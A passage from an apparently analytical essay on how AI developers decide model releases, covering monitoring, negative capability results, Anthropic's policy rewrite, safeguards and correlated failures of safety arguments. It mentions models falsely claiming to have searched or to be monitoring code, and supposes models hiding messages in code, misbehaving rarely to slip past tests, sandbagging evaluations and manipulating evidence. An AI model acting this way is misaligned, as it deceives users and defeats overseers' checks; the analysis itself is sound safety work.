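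So neither method can give *u*, the probability that some unlisted route to harm works. Asking two teams for separate lists is still worthwhile, because one team may find routes that the other misses.

### Watching for missed abilities after release

A developer can also accept that its list is incomplete and look for missed abilities once people are using the model. Millions of users try far more things than any team of testers, and the developer doesn't need to predict what they will find. OpenAI says it learns of incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. It thinks monitoring and similar measures work better than testing the model before release for many manipulation risks, such as influence campaigns.

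Monitoring works well for harms that build up slowly and that the developer can stop. Suppose it notices each harmful use with probability d, harmful uses happen r times a day, and a fix takes t days after the first one it notices. Then, if the uses are independent,

*average number of harmful uses before the fix = 1/d + r × t.*

Suppose an unlisted ability is used ten times a day, the developer notices one use in 20, and a fix takes two days. On average, the ability will be used 20 times by the time the developer notices it and another 20 times before the fix is ready, for a total of 40. A company can tolerate 40 users getting answers from a model that pretended to have done a web search, but not 40 attempts to start an epidemic.

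| Harm from a missed ability | What monitoring after release can do |
|---|---|
| The model pretends to have done a search | Find the habit, so that the developer can correct it |
| An influence campaign that lasts for months | Stop it partway through, if someone recognises the pattern |
| A new way to break into computers | Protect later victims, but not the first ones |
| Reading private messages that an attacker has already copied | Protect future messages only |
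| Release of a new pathogen | Almost nothing, because the pathogen can spread without the model |

Cryptography is an especially bad case. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, after finding a weakness. Moving to a better standard protects new messages but not those already recorded. The victims might never find out, so the press might not either, and an automatic filter might miss the attacker's conversations with the model because they might look like ordinary mathematics.

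Automatic filters can also miss abilities that nobody thought to list, because somebody has to tell them what to look for. Human reports are less limited in this way, but they depend on somebody recognising the harm and connecting it to the model.

OpenAI's criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely reflect the limits of monitoring, since the harms must be immediate or impossible to remedy. But an unlisted danger can cause the same kinds of harm, and monitoring will then fail for the dangers that most needed to be listed.

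Monitoring also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, it can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Monitoring after release is also too late for anything that happens during development, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now also monitors its models during internal use.

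Releasing a model in stages helps with some of this. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber features to a small group of testers before anyone else, according to The National CIO Review. Having fewer users lowers r and lets the developer examine each conversation more closely, which raises d. If harmful uses fall from ten a day to one and the developer notices half of them, the average number of harmful uses before a two-day fix is finished drops from 40 to four. But chosen testers are less likely than criminals to look for harmful uses, so the developer may still discover some abilities only after the wider release.

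## How much a release decision can rest on negative results

A company has to decide whether to release a model before it can watch what the public does with it. It has two main ways to argue that the release is safe. It can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or it can presume that the model has the ability and rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Both fit into one formula:

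*expected harm = p × f × H,*

where p is the probability that the model has the ability, f is the share of the harm that the safeguards fail to prevent, and H is the harm to expect from a model with the ability and no safeguards. A failed test lowers p, and a good filter lowers f. Suppose testing has brought p down to 10%. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 10% of H. A company that skips the tests, sets p to 1 and installs filters that stop 98% of the harm gets it down to 2% of H. Doing both gets it down to 0.2%.

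For weak models, strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability is still the clearest ground for release. This argument holds even if a thief copies the weights and deletes the filters, or if an employee uses an internal version that never had them, and it needs no upkeep. Others think the argument no longer works for capable models. Clymer and colleagues expected this to happen eventually, and by 2026 Anthropic had stopped relying on the argument for one class of weapon.

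### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to adding a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic also hoped that a model crossing such a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, explaining that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

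Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a "grey zone" in which there is no strong case either that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, a package of filters and security measures, in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

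The grey zone matters less for some decisions than for others. If p is 40%, a company has ample reason to install a filter, because a filter is a small burden compared with an epidemic. But a government deciding whether to slow down a whole industry would probably want far better evidence. The old policy used one threshold to trigger both decisions.

#### The incentive not to find an ability

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the higher thresholds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that crossing them would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky likewise writes that risk assessment felt subject to distorting pressure.

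Any release decision that depends on a negative result has a serious problem, because the people who judge whether the tests found an ability work for a company that may lose months of sales if they say yes. This pressure may not matter much when the evidence is clear, but it could determine the verdict when the evidence is ambiguous.

Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences of a positive result. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet the required standard. Many of the more demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Some may currently be impossible for any company. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

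Williams and Freund worry that dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies since 2023, and some may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. Still, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it would break.

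The timing could also lead a sceptic to reasonably suspect that Anthropic raised the threshold because its models were about to reach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold then called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to write an "affirmative case" on reaching the old one.

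In Anthropic's defence, it had already decided not to rely on the verdict about Opus 4.6. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although the old policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold. The new policy requires a broader risk report every three to six months, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold.

### Presuming that the ability is present

By May 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped trying to settle whether a new model crosses CB-1, its threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold" but that Claude Opus 4.8's results were consistent with significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and it applied the safeguards by default. Once safeguards are in place, Anthropic may analyse the threshold in less detail because the answer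 is "less load-bearing" for the overall assessment, just as p hardly matters in the formula if f is small enough.

Anthropic went further with its largest release of June 2026, which offered one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A developer can release a model this way without showing that it is bad at biology.

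OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in August before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold. If it had waited until it was sure, it would have lost almost four weeks.

#### What the presumption costs

Safeguards interrupt harmless work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says Fable 5's safeguards fire on something like 5% of ordinary queries because Anthropic tuned them to avoid missing dangerous ones. If one query in 100,000 came from somebody planning an attack, the safeguards would interrupt about 5,000 harmless queries for every dangerous one. Mowshowitz wants the 5% rate cut to 1% and then 0.1%, but he thinks the interruptions are tolerable because blocked users fall back to Opus 4.8, which they would otherwise be using for everything.

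Filters also make work inside the company. Karnofsky describes how many teams have to run them in production, handle complaints about false alarms and rule on requests for exemptions. He is unsure whether protection against this kind of misuse was worth the effort. A convincing negative result would therefore be useful even to a company willing to presume the worst, because the company could then switch off a filter that annoys customers and occupies engineers.

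#### Safeguards can fail as well

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, adds that the company did not notice the gap at the time and later raised its rating of the risk from known weapons for that period, though no higher than "low". The filters contributed nothing to f for those 133 million conversations. Safety depended on the contractors' intentions and the limits of the models' abilities, both of which the safeguards were meant to make unimportant.

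A case for safeguards also relies on negative results. Testers try to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the protections, and the company cites their failure as evidence that attackers will fail too. So the number of attempts, the testers' skill and the variety of methods matter just as much as in a search for a dangerous ability. Anthropic plans to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined, which would be a demanding standard for the search. If somebody finds a jailbreak after release, the company can often block it within days, whereas it can't easily remove a dangerous ability that testers missed.

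#### Where the presumption runs out

Anthropic still argues from inability at its higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's verdict | What the argument for release relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Hard to be confident for Opus 4.8 in May; crossed by Mythos 5.1 in September | Safeguards |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not crossed by Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty" | Inability, with the biological safeguards as a backup |
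| Automated AI research | Not crossed by Opus 5 in July | Inability |

Evidence that a model lacks a capability can become scarce, as it did for the threshold for automated research. Anthropic used to test its models on a set of automated research tasks. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of them, so Anthropic stopped reporting the results and turned to more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up its researchers. The tasks had been the easiest way to get negative evidence, but a test that every model passes can't support a claim that a model is too weak.

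For Opus 4.8, Anthropic described five failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 working sessions. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was running. These examples are good evidence that the model couldn't replace an experienced researcher. But Anthropic acknowledged that this evidence addresses only one of its two criteria, since a model with major weaknesses might still speed up research dramatically. For example, a model that makes frequent mistakes but can run overnight can be very useful to someone who checks its work.

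Assuming that a model has the ability would be much harder at this threshold than at CB-1, because Anthropic's recommended protections include security against top-tier states and controls that even its chief executive couldn't bypass. A company that can't yet provide those has a strong reason to keep arguing that its model is below the threshold. Developers therefore rely most on claims of inability at the thresholds where their safeguards are weakest.

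### Misuse, autonomous action and the next model

How much a negative result can support also depends on whom or what the claim is about.

For misuse, testers only have to match what people can get out of the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy set specific amounts of testing effort, such as 1% of computing for elicitation. According to the changelog in its current policy, the company replaced some of these in 2024 with a requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. This is demanding, but the effort required is limited because adversaries have limited time and money.

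There is no such end point for an AI system acting on its own. Suppose a model could hide messages in ordinary-looking computer code, using a pattern that no person has noticed. A model trying to coordinate with other copies of itself could use this ability immediately, even though a criminal wouldn't know to ask for it. Testers as capable as any criminal could therefore still miss it.

Anthropic's policy asks for different evidence as models improve. When harm from a misaligned system first becomes plausible, a developer may rely heavily on the limits of what the model can do. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the developer should combine several kinds of evidence, including monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and signs that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage.

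The first claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Later claims concern how likely misalignment is and whether Anthropic would catch the harm in time. Anthropic lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that these abilities might change suddenly with scale.

One covert ability that Anthropic tested in Opus 4.8 was deliberately taking an action only very rarely. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 tasks would have a 97% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without misbehaving. Testers would then correctly put an upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of misbehavior, but the model would still deliberately misbehave about ten times in a million tasks.

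Autonomous systems may also help produce the evidence about themselves. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment while being good at manipulating evidence. A negative result would then be weak evidence unless people could check it in a way the system hadn't influenced.

#### Claims about models that don't exist yet

A company often wants to rely on today's results while it trains the next model, so it needs a forecast as well as a test. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer to leave room for further scaling before a model crossed a threshold. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It now makes informal estimates instead.

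The definition of the threshold for automated research includes a forecast. A company can cross the threshold by observing *or expecting* AI progress at double the normal rate, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

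On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

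Zinner also explains why a company might act on a forecast. Benchmarks are a lagging indicator, so by the time they show faster progress, the research that produced it is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. A negative result for this kind of risk therefore partly reflects the previous year's progress.

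METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" risk. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

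The disagreement was over a very small margin. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical significance, and Anthropic's estimates of an earlier speedup had varied by far more than that depending on the method. A verdict this close to the threshold is therefore weak evidence about the models.

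Outsiders can't easily form their own view. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its reason, that the evidence could help other developers to speed up, is understandable, but it means the public has to trust a reviewer's summary. Mowshowitz has a different complaint about the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argues that the company several times concedes a version of his objections and then reaches the same conclusions anyway.

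*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company had no binding commitment to pause but did so anyway, at least for releases, which counts somewhat against the critics of February's rewrite. But the pause is voluntary, so the company can end it whenever it chooses.

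### Whether several arguments are better than one

A developer with several imperfect arguments may hope that they make up for one another's weaknesses. If two arguments each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Three such arguments would all fail 0.1% of the time.

But arguments often fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the testers have badly underestimated the model because of a poor testing method, and that this would defeat every argument at once. Write s for that shared chance and r for the chance that an argument fails for some reason of its own. Then

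*chance that all k arguments fail = s + (1 − s) × r^k.*

If s is 8% and each argument fails 10% of the time in all, r is about 2.2%.

| Number of arguments | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the 8% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.001% |

The second argument reduces the risk by only a fifth, and the third barely reduces it at all. A safety case with three arguments looks much stronger than one with a single argument, and a reader who assumed the arguments were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of eighty.

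The shared failure is plausible, because a team that leaves an elicitation technique out of one test may well leave it out of the others. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

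Threat lists, capability ceilings and search budgets all depend on good elicitation when a developer uses them to claim that a model can't do something:

- With a threat list, a failed proxy task closes a route to harm only if the model was performing close to its best.
- A ceiling depends on elicitation twice. Testers have to get the best out of the reference model to judge it correctly, and out of the new model to know that it's weaker.
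- A search budget at least makes the effort explicit. The developer still has to assume that attackers have no much better method.

Sampling is a partial exception. A company that tests a model on last month's conversations, with the prompts and tools its customers use, can estimate how the model will behave for those customers even if the test fails to elicit the model's best performance. But it would need that best performance to conclude that the model lacks an ability.

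Safeguards add far more assurance than a fourth set of capability tests would, because they tend to fail for different reasons, such as a filter that nobody switched on. If the inability arguments all fail together 8% of the time and the safeguards independently fail 10% of the time, both fail 0.8% of the time, a tenth of the rate for the inability arguments alone.

Even so, safeguards and tests can miss the same danger, because both usually cover the dangers on the same list. If there is a 5% chance that the list leaves out the danger that matters, tests and filters together can't bring the risk of failure below 5%. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also undermine several safety arguments at once, by doing badly on capability tests and behaving well on tests of its intentions. Anthropic's August report lists this kind of awareness among its limitations.

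A developer can look for these problems by listing, next to each argument, the events that would make it fail. Examining any event that appears more than once is more useful than adding another argument. Suppose the developer gives one of two inability arguments to an outside team with its own tools and prompts, and this cuts the chance that a single event makes both arguments fail from 8% to 2%. If each argument still fails 10% of the time, the chance that both fail, for shared or separate reasons, drops from about 8% to about 2.7%.
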